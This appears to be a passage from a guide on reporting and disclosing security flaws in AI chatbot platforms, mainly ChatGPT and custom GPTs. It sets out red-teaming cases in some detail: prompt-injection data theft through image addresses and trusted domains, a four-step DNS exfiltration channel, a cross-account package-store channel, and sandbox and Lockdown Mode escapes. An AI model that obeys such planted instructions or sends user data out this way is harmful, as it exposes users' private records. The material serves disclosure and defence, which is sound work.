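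None of this applies to a flaw that lets one account read another's files. One confirmed case proves that the barrier between the accounts failed, and the rate only helps the engineers find out why.

### Telling a real leak from an invented one

A chatbot can invent convincing private data, even if it produces that data in 20 conversations out of 20. The best safeguard against mistaking invented data for a leak is planted marker text, like the random code in the dummy-file test. The report should give the code, the name of the file and when the researcher uploaded it, so that the operator can check them against its records.

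The marker has to be unpublished text, because a model may be able to recite part of a well-known textbook from its training without opening the copy that a builder uploaded.

Sometimes there is no marker, because the finder came across the flaw in normal use or was after a system prompt that somebody else wrote. Repeated runs then help, since invented details tend to change from one conversation to the next. *Just Ask* (2026) used consistency to check system prompts that AI agents had extracted from leading models. For Grok 4.1 Fast, it also compared the extracted prompt with the official one published by the developer, xAI. The two scored 0.89 for similarity in meaning, and the extracted version got the structure and several product details right.

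That supports consistency as a test, but a high similarity in meaning doesn't show that every sentence is genuine. A model can also produce the same wrong text repeatedly, especially for something as formulaic as a system prompt. Consistent replies justify a report, but it should describe the text as probable, not confirmed.

Comparing answers with known files shows how often plausible answers are wrong. In the file-name test by Shen and colleagues, accuracy was 0.842 with code execution and 0.654 without it, probably in large part because code execution lets a model list the files' folder. The researchers could rely on their list of true names because two kinds of server message paired the same names with the same file identifiers.

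A mismatch between a leaked prompt and the current one can also mislead. *AISPA* (2026), a project to audit system prompts, took 88 collected prompts and searched other people's collections for the same products. It found matches for 50, but only 22 of those overlapped by more than 70%, because some collectors had included tool definitions and others had not, and companies had changed their prompts between extractions. Two versions of GPT-5's prompt shared 26.1% of their text because the collectors had extracted them on different dates with different tools. Unless the report gives the date and the tools in use, a reviewer who compares a leaked prompt with today's version could wrongly conclude that the model invented it.

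### The disputed leak in ChatGPT

In one case on Bugcrowd, nobody outside the operator could tell whether the data was real. Uzonyi (2026), in *URGENT*, describes receiving what appeared to be a stranger's medical information during ordinary use of ChatGPT. He had planted no marker because he was not testing anything.

Reviewers closed his first report as not reproducible, asked for proof of impact, and treated a follow-up as a duplicate. He filed again under a title that began with "URGENT". The programme later reopened the closed report, explaining that a broader internal review had validated an underlying technical issue, which "occurred only in narrow conditions". The report received Bugcrowd's top priority, P1, and a $2,000 reward.

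Uzonyi's account and OpenAI's differ on the most important fact. His summary says that OpenAI confirmed the output as authentic data from another user, including health information. OpenAI acknowledged only that he had seen unexpected output that appeared to contain potentially sensitive information unrelated to his conversation, and that it had fixed the underlying issue. His own write-up records that OpenAI did not confirm that the content was real, belonged to another user, or included personal or health information.

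There was probably a real fault in how ChatGPT handled data, since a plain hallucination would be unlikely to receive a P1 rating and a repair. The public record does not establish that a patient's details leaked. Uzonyi had no access to OpenAI's systems, but he offers two hypotheses about the cause. ChatGPT may have reused stored computation from someone else's conversation, or a search of uploaded files may have included files that weren't his.

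The title of his last report probably didn't help. It gave prompt injection as the cause, although by his own account nobody had injected anything, and he now calls the label "a terminology artifact". A reviewer who took the title literally would have looked for an attack that did not exist.

Uzonyi argues that a programme should not close a report of another person's data until someone with access to internal records has checked whether the data is genuine. This seems right, because repeating the conversation cannot show whether it is. He also wants reviewers to treat specific, coherent details as a reason to check. Such details are still weak evidence, since language models are good at inventing dates and diagnoses. The finder can make the check easier by sending the conversation's identifier and exact time before deleting anything. The operator can then look up the exchange without the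 finder copying a stranger's medical record into a form.

### Scoring the severity

P1 is a rating on Bugcrowd's own scale. Many security teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns a few multiple-choice judgements into a score from 0 to 10. Version 4.0 came out in 2023, but version 3.1 is still widely used.

The malicious tax chatbot is a good test of it. An attacker publishes the chatbot, a freelancer talks to it, and it sends the conversation to the attacker's server. The scorer might choose these values:

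| Question | Answer | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Where can the attack come from? | Anywhere on the network | 0.85 |
| How complex is it? | Low complexity | 0.77 |
| What privileges does the attacker need? | None, or low | 0.85, or 0.62 |
| Must a victim do something? | Yes, talk to the chatbot | 0.62 |
| How much confidentiality is lost? | High | 0.56 |
| Does the attack alter data or interrupt the service? | No | 0 |

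If the damage stays within the system that has the flaw, the score is the sum of impact and exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place. The impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.60. If the attacker needs no privileges, the exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62, or about 2.84. The total of 6.43 rounds up to 6.5. If publishing a chatbot counts as a low privilege, the exploitability drops to 2.07 and the score to 5.7. Both scores are in the "medium" band, which runs from 4.0 to 6.9.

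Rating the flaw as requiring no privileges seems fairer where anyone can sign up and publish within minutes, and low privileges where the platform vets its builders. Other judgements affect the score more. If the scorer rates the loss of confidentiality as low, because the chatbot gets only fragments of the conversation, the score falls from 6.5 to 4.3. If the damage reaches a separate system, such as the freelancer's connected cloud storage, the formula changes and the score rises to 7.4, which is "high". A finder should list these choices with the score, so that a reviewer can disagree with one without dismissing the rest.

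The base score doesn't account for the number of people affected, so a flaw in a chatbot with ten users scores the same as one in a chatbot with ten million. It reflects the attack's success rate only through a choice between low and high complexity. It also leaves out whether the freelancer could notice the theft and how much it would harm him if the tax authority saw the conversation. A chatbot that invents tax deductions has no meaningful score, because no one has breached a system. A sentence or two about the likely victims is more useful than debating small differences in the score.

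### One form for several recipients

FLARE-AI, the form that Longpre and colleagues designed after their survey of reporting channels, collects most of this information in eight steps.

It opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question stops the normal report and directs the person to the appropriate authorities. The other two answers determine the type of report (real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard) and which questions follow. Someone reporting that a chatbot invented a tax deduction, for example, can skip the questions about an attacker's resources.

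In the second step, the reporter names the affected system and can add contact details. Later steps cover the kinds of harm, a description, the people affected, any policies the flaw may violate, the evidence and the reporter's plans for publication. The form has separate questions about severity for individuals and for society because academic researchers had pointed out that a subtle falsehood that barely matters to one person may matter a great deal across millions. In the eighth step, the reporter downloads the finished report and chooses who should get it.

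The form preselects recipients based on the earlier answers. It adds the developer if the reporter names a model, CERT/CC if the flaw is a security vulnerability, and the incident databases if harm has already happened. The report is in a structured format that the recipients' software can read, and FLARE-AI does not keep a copy on its servers by default. Reports sent to CERT/CC enter its case-handling system, VINCE. Staff review them and may arrange disclosure with other affected companies or issue a CVE number, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

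*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes the form as a demo that, at launch, delivered reports to only a few organisations. A finder should therefore also send the downloaded report through the operator's own channel, at least until the operator confirms that it has arrived. The finder should also check the preselected list, because it can include public databases. The form is designed to send databases only public information and developers the full technical details, but if the flaw is unrepaired, it is safer to leave the databases out at first.

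The hardest part of designing the report form was deciding how long it should be. Security researchers warned that a long form with many compulsory fields would put people off reporting. Developers and coordinators wanted more detail because they can do little with a report they cannot reproduce or pass to the right team. Both concerns are reasonable. A short form brings in incomplete reports that someone has to follow up, while a long one deters some people from reporting without anyone knowing what was missed.

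Longpre and colleagues' template has six required fields and up to 30 in all, with an "unknown" option for questions that need specialist knowledge. An earlier template, in Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), also reduced the work by having the system fill in some fields.

Under this compromise, the reporter decides how much detail is enough. In FLARE-AI, steps to reproduce the flaw and statistics on how often it occurs are both optional, so a report can meet the form's requirements and still be impossible to check. Even the paper's sample report is confusing. It names GPT-3.5 Turbo as the affected system, but its description says the finder extracted data from two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage. A reviewer who relied on the system field could test the wrong model.

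## How operators have repaired reported flaws

When an operator says it has fixed a flaw, the finder usually can't see what changed, because the platform's code is private. The operator may have removed the cause or only blocked the particular attack in the report. Published cases help to distinguish these two kinds of repair. Most concern OpenAI, whose GPTs seem to have attracted more outside research than any other custom chatbots.

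### The first repairs to GPTs

When GPTs launched in November 2023, one of OpenAI's interfaces returned details that the website did not show. Yu and colleagues found that these included the names and sizes of knowledge files, as well as the definitions of builders' connections to outside services, which a competitor could copy. They told OpenAI before publishing, and OpenAI stopped the interface from answering such queries. Users could still persuade a GPT to reveal its files, and the hidden message that Shen and colleagues later found also exposed file names and sizes.

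Exposed file details can make a worse attack possible. Imperva's *XSS Marks the Spot* describes a flaw that let any account download a public GPT's knowledge files if it had the identifiers for the GPT and the file. The data that Yu and colleagues got from the interface included file identifiers. If both flaws were open at the same time, an attacker could have taken the files without talking to the chatbot.

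OpenAI was slower to fix a leak through images. In spring 2023, security researchers Johann Rehberger and Roman Samoilenko independently found that planted text could make ChatGPT load an invisible image from an attacker's site and include part of the conversation in the image's address. OpenAI replied that this was a feature it did not plan to address, according to SecurityWeek's *Malicious GPT Can Phish Credentials, Exfiltrate Them to External Server*. Microsoft, Google and Anthropic released fixes for similar problems in Bing Chat, Bard and Claude.

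In December 2023, Rehberger published a GPT called The Thief, which asked for the user's email address and password during a game of tic-tac-toe and sent them out by the same route. OpenAI soon began restricting such images on its website. The attack still worked in the mobile apps, and Rehberger found that the restriction did not fully stop it on the website. If an operator responds to a report with "that is a feature", the finder can usefully check whether competitors have treated the same behaviour as a flaw.

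In early November 2023, Rehberger had reported another problem, which he describes in *ChatGPT: Lack of Isolation between Code Interpreter Sessions of GPTs* on his blog Embrace The Red. All the GPTs a person used shared one workspace for running code. If the freelancer uploaded his bank statements to ChatGPT and then opened a stranger's GPT with code execution on, that GPT could read or overwrite the statements. Builders were at risk too, because a private GPT's knowledge files went into the shared workspace as soon as it ran any code.

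OpenAI confirmed that this was a security problem but did not answer later questions about its progress. It switched code execution off by default for new GPTs, which reduced the number of GPTs at risk but did not separate users' files. Rehberger published after more than 90 days. OpenAI repaired the flaw in May 2024, about six months after his report. He had recommended a separate workspace for every GPT session, which would remove the cause, but his brief update does not record whether OpenAI did that.

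A flaw from 2025 put the operator itself at risk. SecurityWeek reported that a researcher had used custom GPTs to obtain an access token for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The technique, server-side request forgery, makes somebody else's server send a request that the attacker could not send directly. A custom GPT's action makes OpenAI's servers contact an address the builder chooses. If the builder can direct that request to an internal address, the reply may contain credentials meant only for the operator's own machines. OpenAI repaired the flaw. For a full repair, an operator must both block requests to internal addresses and cancel the leaked token, because the token could still work after the addresses are blocked.

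### Repairs that rely on trusted addresses

OpenAI's main fix for the image leak was url_safe, a check that determines whether ChatGPT may load a web address while untrusted text is in the conversation. However, a trusted site can pass data to strangers. Tenable (2025), a security company, bypassed the check with links from Microsoft's search engine Bing, which the check allowed even though they forward visitors to third-party sites. Tenable first contacted OpenAI in December 2024 and published its advisory with no repair in place.

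Rehberger found a similar gap in a trusted Microsoft domain where anyone can rent storage and read the log of visits. He adds in Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* that some of the bypasses he reported in October 2024 still worked in 2025.

On 28 July 2025, the security firm Noma reported a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building business agents. An attacker could hide instructions in a public enquiry form, and an agent that later read the enquiry would send customer records to an address on Salesforce's list of trusted sites. One domain on the list had expired, and Noma had bought it for about $5. Salesforce took back the domain and began enforcing a stricter list for its agents on 8 September, six weeks after the report. Noma published its findings on 25 September.

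Stricter rules about addresses can also fail. In September 2025, the security firm Radware disclosed ShadowLeak, an attack that stole data through ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. OpenAI blocked it, but *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* reports that Radware revived it "with modest effort". OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from adding anything to an address, so Radware supplied a ready-made address for each letter, much as Schwartzman had done in the 2024 report that OpenAI's bounty programme turned away.

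Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) is the most detailed public record of a failed repair. A link to ChatGPT could contain a question, which ChatGPT submitted as soon as the page opened. An attacker could therefore put instructions in a link, and if the victim clicked it, ChatGPT would run them in the victim's account.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
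|---|---|
| 15 April | Tenable reports the flaw |
| 22 April | OpenAI releases a repair to 1% of users |
| 30 April | OpenAI says that everyone now has the repair |
| 6 May | Tenable finds that the attack still works |
| 8 May | OpenAI asks for ideas, and Tenable suggests some |
| 18 May to 29 June | Tenable asks twice for news, then warns that it will publish in two weeks |
| 10 July | Tenable reminds OpenAI that it will publish on 14 July |
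| 11 July | OpenAI says it has improved url_safe and limited automatic submission |

The second repair used a label that browsers attach to a request to show whether the visitor came from another site. This addressed the cause more directly, since the danger came from links from strangers that triggered a submission automatically. The repair came 87 days after the first report. Without Tenable's retest, OpenAI might still have believed it had finished on the fifteenth.

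### The "personal doctor" GPT

In 2026, Check Point Research, part of the Israeli security company Check Point, showed how a custom chatbot could secretly steal a patient's details. It built a GPT that acted as a personal doctor. The user described some symptoms, uploaded a PDF of laboratory results that included the patient's name, and asked for an interpretation. The GPT gave a normal-looking answer while a server the researchers controlled received the patient's identity and the model's medical assessment.

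The data left through the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. The workspace where ChatGPT runs code could not open ordinary internet connections, but it could still look up domain names. As Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) explains, this is enough to carry data:

1. A program in the workspace cuts the stolen text into short pieces and encodes them in characters that a domain name may contain.
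2. It puts each piece in front of a domain that the attacker owns and asks for the address of the resulting name.
3. Directory servers pass the question along until it reaches the one responsible for that domain, which the attacker runs.
4. The attacker reads the pieces from the incoming questions and joins them up.

A full domain name can have only about 250 characters, so sending a long document would take many lookups. A summary would take only a few and may be more useful to a thief than the laboratory results.

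The attacker's server could also send commands back through the channel in its answers, which gave the attacker direct control of the workspace. The results of those commands went to the attacker without passing through the checks on ChatGPT's replies.

The user had no good way to notice this. An approval dialog normally appears before a GPT sends data to an outside service, but none appeared here because the platform did not count a name lookup as sending data. When the user asked whether the file had gone anywhere, ChatGPT answered confidently that it had not, based on the assumption that the workspace could not send anything out.

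The attack also worked without a GPT if a victim pasted the same instructions into an ordinary chat. Check Point suggests people would do this if an advertisement promised free premium features. A GPT makes the attack easier because the instructions are already in place when the victim opens it.

OpenAI told Check Point that it had already identified the underlying problem internally. It completed the repair on 20 February 2026. Check Point published its account 38 days later and did not mention a bounty.

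OpenAI's claim that it found the flaw first is plausible, since security engineers have known about smuggling data through DNS for decades, but outsiders cannot check it. Nor is it entirely to OpenAI's credit, because if the company knew first, the flaw was open for some time while people typed medical questions into a system that OpenAI described as sealed. Check Point does not give the date of its report, so readers cannot work out how long the repair took. A finder who is told that the operator already knew about a flaw can reasonably ask when the operator opened its internal record of it. The answer may affect the finder's reward, because operators commonly pay bounties only for flaws they did not already know about.

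Check Point also doesn't say how OpenAI closed the channel, whether anyone retested it, or whether anyone had abused it. OpenAI is better placed to tell whether it was abused, because sending stolen data through DNS lookups tends to produce long, random-looking names under a single domain, which an operator can search for if it has kept its records.

### A clipboard shared between accounts

On 8 September 2026, Check Point Research published a report on a second hidden channel, this one between two ChatGPT accounts. Code workspaces sometimes need extra software, and OpenAI had them fetch it from an internal package store to avoid giving them internet access. Workspaces belonging to different accounts could not contact each other, but they could all reach the store.

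The store let any workspace attach notes to a package and read the notes that others had attached. An attacker could leave a task in a note, and the victim's ChatGPT session would carry it out with the victim's permissions and leave the result for the attacker to collect. The attacker first had to get the session to look for the note. Divya (2026), in *ChatGPT Flaw Could Let Attackers Steal Gmail Data Across User Accounts*, lists a shared conversation, a malicious prompt and a custom GPT's configuration as ways to do this. In Check Point's test, ChatGPT fetched email from the victim's connected Gmail account while answering an unrelated question.

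According to medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026), the victim saw the usual answer, and the only clue was a label beside it that appeared after the session had already read the data. Medianet also reports that Check Point said it had demonstrated the weakness before the activity that led to a break-in at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Check Point traced both cases to the same internal service, according to medianet.

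OpenAI confirmed that it had taken the store out of service. This closes the channel that Check Point used, but workspaces presumably still need software from somewhere. The flaw is gone for good only if they cannot write to whatever replaced the store. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports Check Point's warning that other companies' AI platforms may have the same design.

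In July 2026, a flaw was also reported in OpenAI's tool for building workspace agents. *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a single phishing link could have let attackers create malicious agents. An agent created this way could keep working after the fix, so the operator or the workspace's administrator would have to find and remove it.

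### Two ways out of the same preview

In October 2026, researchers at the security firm Parameter found that an attacker could use a shared ChatGPT conversation to take over the account of anyone who opened it while signed in. This gave the attacker the victim's access to ChatGPT, which would include any private chats with custom chatbots, although the attack itself did not need a custom chatbot.

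ChatGPT can turn HTML, the code behind web pages, into a small working page called a preview. The preview runs in a sandbox, a frame that cannot read the ChatGPT page around it. Goyal (2026), in *Do the Math*, explains that the sandbox itself did not fail. The weak point was a graph in the same conversation, which loaded a mathematics library called MathLive into the main page. MathLive accepted messages about its on-screen keyboard without checking who had sent them. The preview sent it a keyboard layout containing HTML, and MathLive placed that HTML in the main page, where it created a new frame without a sandbox.

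The one remaining barrier was a policy limiting which sites could supply scripts to the page. It allowed scripts from YouTube, and the researchers found a YouTube address that returned code they had written. The code listed the victim's conversations, opened a private one and sent part of it to the researchers' server. They tested this only between test accounts.

Cornelißen (2026) gives the timeline in *ChatGPT: Geteilter Chat las fremde Konten aus*. Parameter reported the flaw on 18 October. By 21 October, OpenAI had reproduced it and raised its priority from P2 to P1. Over the next two days, the company repaired one of the two versions of its website and changed the script policy to block part of the attack. It repaired the other version on 26 October, closed the report and paid $5,000. Parameter published on 28 October.

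In *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison calls the payment "a bit cheap for a vulnerability this serious". It is a sixth of the $30,000 that Pogorelec reported as the usual ceiling for a critical ChatGPT vulnerability.

Blocking a late step in the attack first was sensible because it was quick and protected people while engineers worked on the cause. But The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026) points out that blocking YouTube alone would still have let an untrusted preview push HTML into the main page. By 26 October, both versions of the site rejected the messages the attack depended on. MathLive is a public library, so other websites that use it may need a similar repair.

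Check Point had already found another way out of the preview but did not publish it until 5 November. Its attack got around Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits what can leave a conversation. ChatGPT controlled popup windows by replacing the browser's command for opening them with one that asked the user first. However, a page in the preview could create another frame inside itself, where the original command still worked, and the sandbox was set to let the popup escape its restrictions. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) lists a malicious GPT among the ways to deliver the attack. *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup* (Duggan, 2026) reports that in the older desktop app, such a GPT could send off the whole chat without a click from the user.

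OpenAI told Check Point on 18 September that it had removed the two permissions that let the preview open popups and let those popups escape its restrictions. Check Point tried the attack again and it failed. This is a strong repair because the browser now blocks the popup, whatever code runs in the preview. If OpenAI had only intercepted one more command, an attacker could still have looked for another unaltered copy.

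Check Point told The Hacker News that the two flaws are different vulnerabilities in the same component. Parameter found the second flaw on 13 October, 25 days after OpenAI had fixed the one Check Point found. Fixing one flaw well is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the component is safe.

### Why prompt leakage has no comparable repair

Engineers could fix these flaws because each had a cause in ordinary code, which they could correct by, for example, removing a permission or checking a sender. When a model recites its system prompt, there is no comparable fault in the code. An operator could retrain the model to disclose less, but Yang and colleagues note that the same model usually serves many other products, which retraining might make worse.

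The LeakBench test compares seven defences that do not change the model. It has 50 realistic system prompts and, for each of three small open models, 200 hostile requests. Some of these requests came from public collections, researchers wrote others, and an algorithm that searches for effective wording generated the rest. LeakBench also includes about 100 ordinary questions for each system prompt, to check that the chatbot still does its job. Another model scored the replies from 1 to 10, both for how much of the system prompt they leaked and for their quality.

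The scores below are averages over the three models, except for PromptObfuscation, which could run on only two.

| Defence | Approach | Leakage (lower is better) | Answer quality (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Insertion | Changes the wording of the prompt | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| Repeated Prefix | Changes the wording of the prompt | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| Fake Prompt | Changes the wording of the prompt | 5.7 | 6.9 |
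| Only Local Lookup | Changes the wording of the prompt | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| PromptKeeper | Checks replies and suppresses suspected leaks | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| PromptObfuscation | Replaces the prompt's words with tuned numbers | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| SysVec | Replaces the prompt's words with tuned numbers | 1.4 | 4.2 |

PromptObfuscation and SysVec bring leakage close to the lowest possible score. But chatbots using either of these defences, or PromptKeeper, give answers that score between a third and two fifths lower than those of chatbots with only a reworded prompt. With PromptObfuscation or SysVec, the accountant's chatbot would reveal little of her instructions but give her clients noticeably worse tax advice. Few builders would accept worse answers to protect a rule about discussing only income tax.

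The loss of quality has different causes. PromptKeeper relies on normal replies being statistically similar, so it flags some of the varied answers to open-ended questions as leaks. On one of the three models it also let through about as much as the reworded prompts did. PromptObfuscation and SysVec learn what a prompt does from sample questions and answers, so any behaviour missing from the samples may be lost. Yang and colleagues also tried DataSentinel, a prompt-injection detector, which caught only 38.3% of the hostile requests. Many requests for a system prompt don't try to take over the chatbot, so they lack the signs it detects.

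The researchers' own soft-prompt defence loses less quality because it keeps the builder's original wording. Tuning it is also nearly three times as fast on average as tuning PromptObfuscation or SysVec. An operator would still have a lot of tuning to do, since the method fits the soft prompt to a particular system prompt and would probably need repeating when a builder edits that prompt.

Results from such small models may not carry over to commercial chatbots. The comparison also leaves out an undefended chatbot, so it cannot show whether the reworded prompts helped, or by how much. The general pattern is still believable, because anything that changes what the model reads or blocks what it writes can also affect honest users.

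Builders can completely repair one part of the problem, exposed keys, by cancelling them. The travel planner's builder cancelled its exposed mapping key, so the leaked key is useless whether or not the chatbot still reveals its prompt.

### What to retest after a repair

A finder who is retesting a flaw should first check whether the repair has reached all users. On 22 April 2025, only 1% of users had OpenAI's first repair of the link flaw. A tester in that group might have assumed that everyone had it. A retest also needs the same permission as the original test.

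The finder then repeats the original steps on their own accounts, in every version of the website and apps available to users. OpenAI's restriction on images reached the website before the mobile apps, and its repair for Parameter's attack reached one version of the website before the other. It also helps to confirm that the harmless parts of the test still work. If the preview no longer opens, for example, the attack will fail, but it may work again once the preview is restored.

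The finder can next try small changes to the attack. If the operator has blocked one address, the finder can try another of the same kind. If it has blocked the last step of a chain, the finder can check whether the earlier steps still work. SecurityWeek reported that in 2023, before OpenAI had a bounty programme, a researcher named Fathi got around the company's repair of an account-takeover flaw by changing the attack. The flaw involved a cache, a server that stores copies of pages to deliver them quickly. An attacker could make the cache store a victim's private data and then collect the copy. Fathi's modified attack exposed chat titles and full conversations, and he worked with OpenAI on a complete repair.

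If the repair changes how a model behaves, a few failed attacks prove little. After *n* independent attempts with no success, the highest success rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is:

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*

Suppose an attack worked in 15 of 20 attempts before the repair and in none of 20 afterwards. The repair has clearly helped, but the true rate could still be as high as 14%. Ruling out a rate above 5% takes about 60 failed attempts, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300. These figures apply only to the wording that the finder tested, and only until the operator changes the model. A repair in ordinary code, such as removing the popup permissions, needs far fewer test attempts, though a later update could undo it too.

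The finder should also ask the operator about anything the attack may have left behind, because the finder can check only their own test account, while the operator can check everyone's. Radware's revived version of ShadowLeak planted entries in ChatGPT's long-term memory, and blocking new entries would not erase old ones. Leaked tokens and malicious agents can also outlast a repair.

### Which cases become public

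Most of these public accounts end with a repair, partly because finders normally wait for one before they publish. There may be no public account of a flaw that the operator is still fixing or has quietly decided not to fix.

Published cases can overstate the share of flaws that operators repair. Suppose finders report 100 real flaws and the operator repairs 60. If finders publish 80% of the repaired cases and 20% of the others, the public sees 48 repaired flaws and 8 unrepaired ones. The operator appears to have repaired 86% of flaws, although the true figure is 60%. Quick repairs also become public sooner. Parameter's write-up appeared ten days after its report, while a flaw reported on the same day that takes six months to fix would still be secret.

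Bounty rules can stop researchers from publishing details of a flaw even after it has been repaired. Uzonyi wrote in a July 2026 draft that the flaw he reported had been repaired, but OpenAI had not approved publication and had so far allowed him to say only that he had submitted a report and received an award. In *OpenAI – vulnerability responsible disclosure*, a researcher who posts as requilence describes avoiding the bounty programme because they believed its terms forbid disclosure even after a repair. The researcher had reported a flaw that exposed other people's chat responses, received only an automatic reply, and published while the flaw was still open.

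Cases like that one, Tenable's advisory on Bing links and Schwartzman's paper have the opposite effect, because a finder whom an operator ignores has a strong motive to publish, but they are probably too few to correct the imbalance. Operators also find flaws themselves, as OpenAI says it did with the DNS channel, and the public would seldom hear of those flaws unless an outsider found them too.

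## Choosing when to publish and whom to notify

After reporting a flaw to the operator, the finder has to decide when to tell everyone else. Most finders give the operator a fixed number of days first. The usual deadlines come from disclosing flaws in software that customers install on their own machines, and they only partly suit hosted chatbots.

### How long finders wait

CERT/CC normally publishes a flaw 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a fix exists. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows it to publish sooner if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, and later if the fix requires changing a technical standard. CERT/CC thinks 45 days is already hard for a large organisation to meet and doubts that a shorter limit would help. It also rejects waiting indefinitely, because people who find flaws and see no prospect of publication often publish on their own to force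 a fix.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, set the best-known deadline, 90 days. Until 13 November 2026, it also waited up to 30 more days after a repair before publishing, so that users could install the repair. The deadline will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that AI has made attackers more likely to find the same flaw independently and lets them work out a flaw from its repair almost at once.

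Anthropic made a similar change three days later for flaws it finds in other organisations' software. From 1 January 2027, it will allow 30 days for the more serious flaws and 45 for the rest, down from 90, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Anthropic keeps a seven-day limit for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

The risk that someone else will find a flaw affects how long it can safely be kept private. Suppose there is a 10% chance of this in any 30 days. The flaw then has a 73% chance of staying private for 90 days (0.9³). If better tools raise the monthly risk to 30%, that chance drops to 34%, but the flaw would still have a 70% chance of staying private until a 30-day deadline.

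The international standard on vulnerability disclosure, ISO/IEC 29147, sets no universal deadline. It covers how companies should receive reports and publish advisories.

Operators generally want the publication date to depend on the repair. OpenAI's 2024 bounty rules require finders to keep a flaw confidential until the company authorises publication, which it aims to do within 90 days of the report. In its policy on CVE numbers, OpenAI (2025) asks finders to stay silent while it works on a repair and offers to agree on a date afterwards. Anthropic asks finders not to reveal even that a flaw exists until they have its written confirmation. Google asks for reasonable notice and says "we buy bugs, not silence", although it pays only finders who give it time to make a repair. Under Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, a finder who sets a deadline for the repair loses the bounty, and finders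 must withhold detailed attack code for 30 days after the repair.

OpenAI and Anthropic give themselves more freedom when reporting flaws than they give people who report flaws to them. Anthropic now sets deadlines for other software makers, but people who report flaws to Anthropic still have to wait for written confirmation. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no timetable, but it lets OpenAI publish without the other company's consent if that company is unresponsive or has not acted diligently. A finder negotiating with OpenAI could reasonably ask for the same terms.

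### Deadlines when only the operator can make the repair

A disclosure deadline for installed software has to allow time for the vendor to write a fix and for customers to install it. Customers of a hosted platform have nothing to install, so 30 or 45 days seems a fair limit for an ordinary coding flaw, and 90 looks generous. Microsoft's further 30 days of silence would protect few people once a hosted platform is fixed, unless older apps remain vulnerable or another platform has the same flaw.

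Software makers warned Project Zero about two side effects of short deadlines. A company might repair a flaw with a deadline before a worse one that has none, and a company that cannot meet the deadline might stop trying. The second concern seems especially relevant to small chatbot operators that rent their model from someone else. Project Zero responded by shortening its deadline in stages.

A fixed date also avoids arguments about whether the operator has really repaired the flaw. Silvanovich notes that these are particularly hard to settle when the code is not public, which is usual for chatbot platforms. Project Zero will still track repairs, but publication no longer depends on them.

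Deadlines work less well for flaws in a model's behaviour. Google accepts that a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks and that preventing them all may be infeasible. Delaying publication protects nobody if no repair is coming. Yang and colleagues published their leakage rates while still waiting to hear what the six operators would do.

A finder can still use the time before publication to warn people. The finder might give the operator 30 days to correct what it tells builders, and meanwhile contact builders whose secrets are exposed. The finder can then publish how often the attack works without giving its wording. Even that may attract imitators, but for prompt leakage the extra risk is small because effective requests are already public.

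### Whether deadlines speed up repairs

Project Zero's own records are the most detailed evidence that deadlines work. For over a decade before the team existed, its researchers let software makers choose the publication date. Project Zero (2019, updated July 2025) reports that many fixes took more than six months and some never came.

From February 2015 to that update, makers repaired 1,629 of 1,927 flaws (84.5%) within 90 days. They repaired another 238, about 80% of the 298 that missed the deadline, during a 14-day extension that Project Zero granted only to makers that committed to finishing within it. That suggests the makers timed their work to the deadline. Project Zero also reports that one maker's response became 40% faster over seven years and that another began releasing security updates twice as often. But Project Zero chose those two examples, and much else changed in the meantime.

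*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) offers some independent support. It used CERT/CC's records and found that, at any given moment, a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch once the flaw was public.

Both sources concern conventional software, and an unknown researcher has less influence than a team at Google. Project Zero also acknowledges that some makers handled its reports ahead of others that had no deadline, so part of the improvement may have come from delaying fixes for flaws that other people reported. Deadlines probably do speed up repairs to hosted chatbots, but we can only guess by how much.

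### When the operator is silent, refuses or forbids publication

A finder's choices depend partly on what they agreed to before reporting. CERT/CC advises finders to check for a non-disclosure agreement first. The one in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* covers even jailbreaks that Anthropic has resolved. A finder who breaks such an agreement could lose the reward and any safe harbour, and might be sued. Anyone who expects to publish should consider giving up the bounty and reporting by email, with a proposed publication date in the first message. Finders must not use that date as a bargaining tool. Microsoft forbids threatening to publish in order to obtain a reward or change a decision about a report.

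If the operator doesn't reply, the finder can turn to a coordinator. Anthropic plans to do this after 15 days, half its previous wait. CERT/CC, one such coordinator, can publish even if the operator never answers. It passes on the finder's name unless asked not to.

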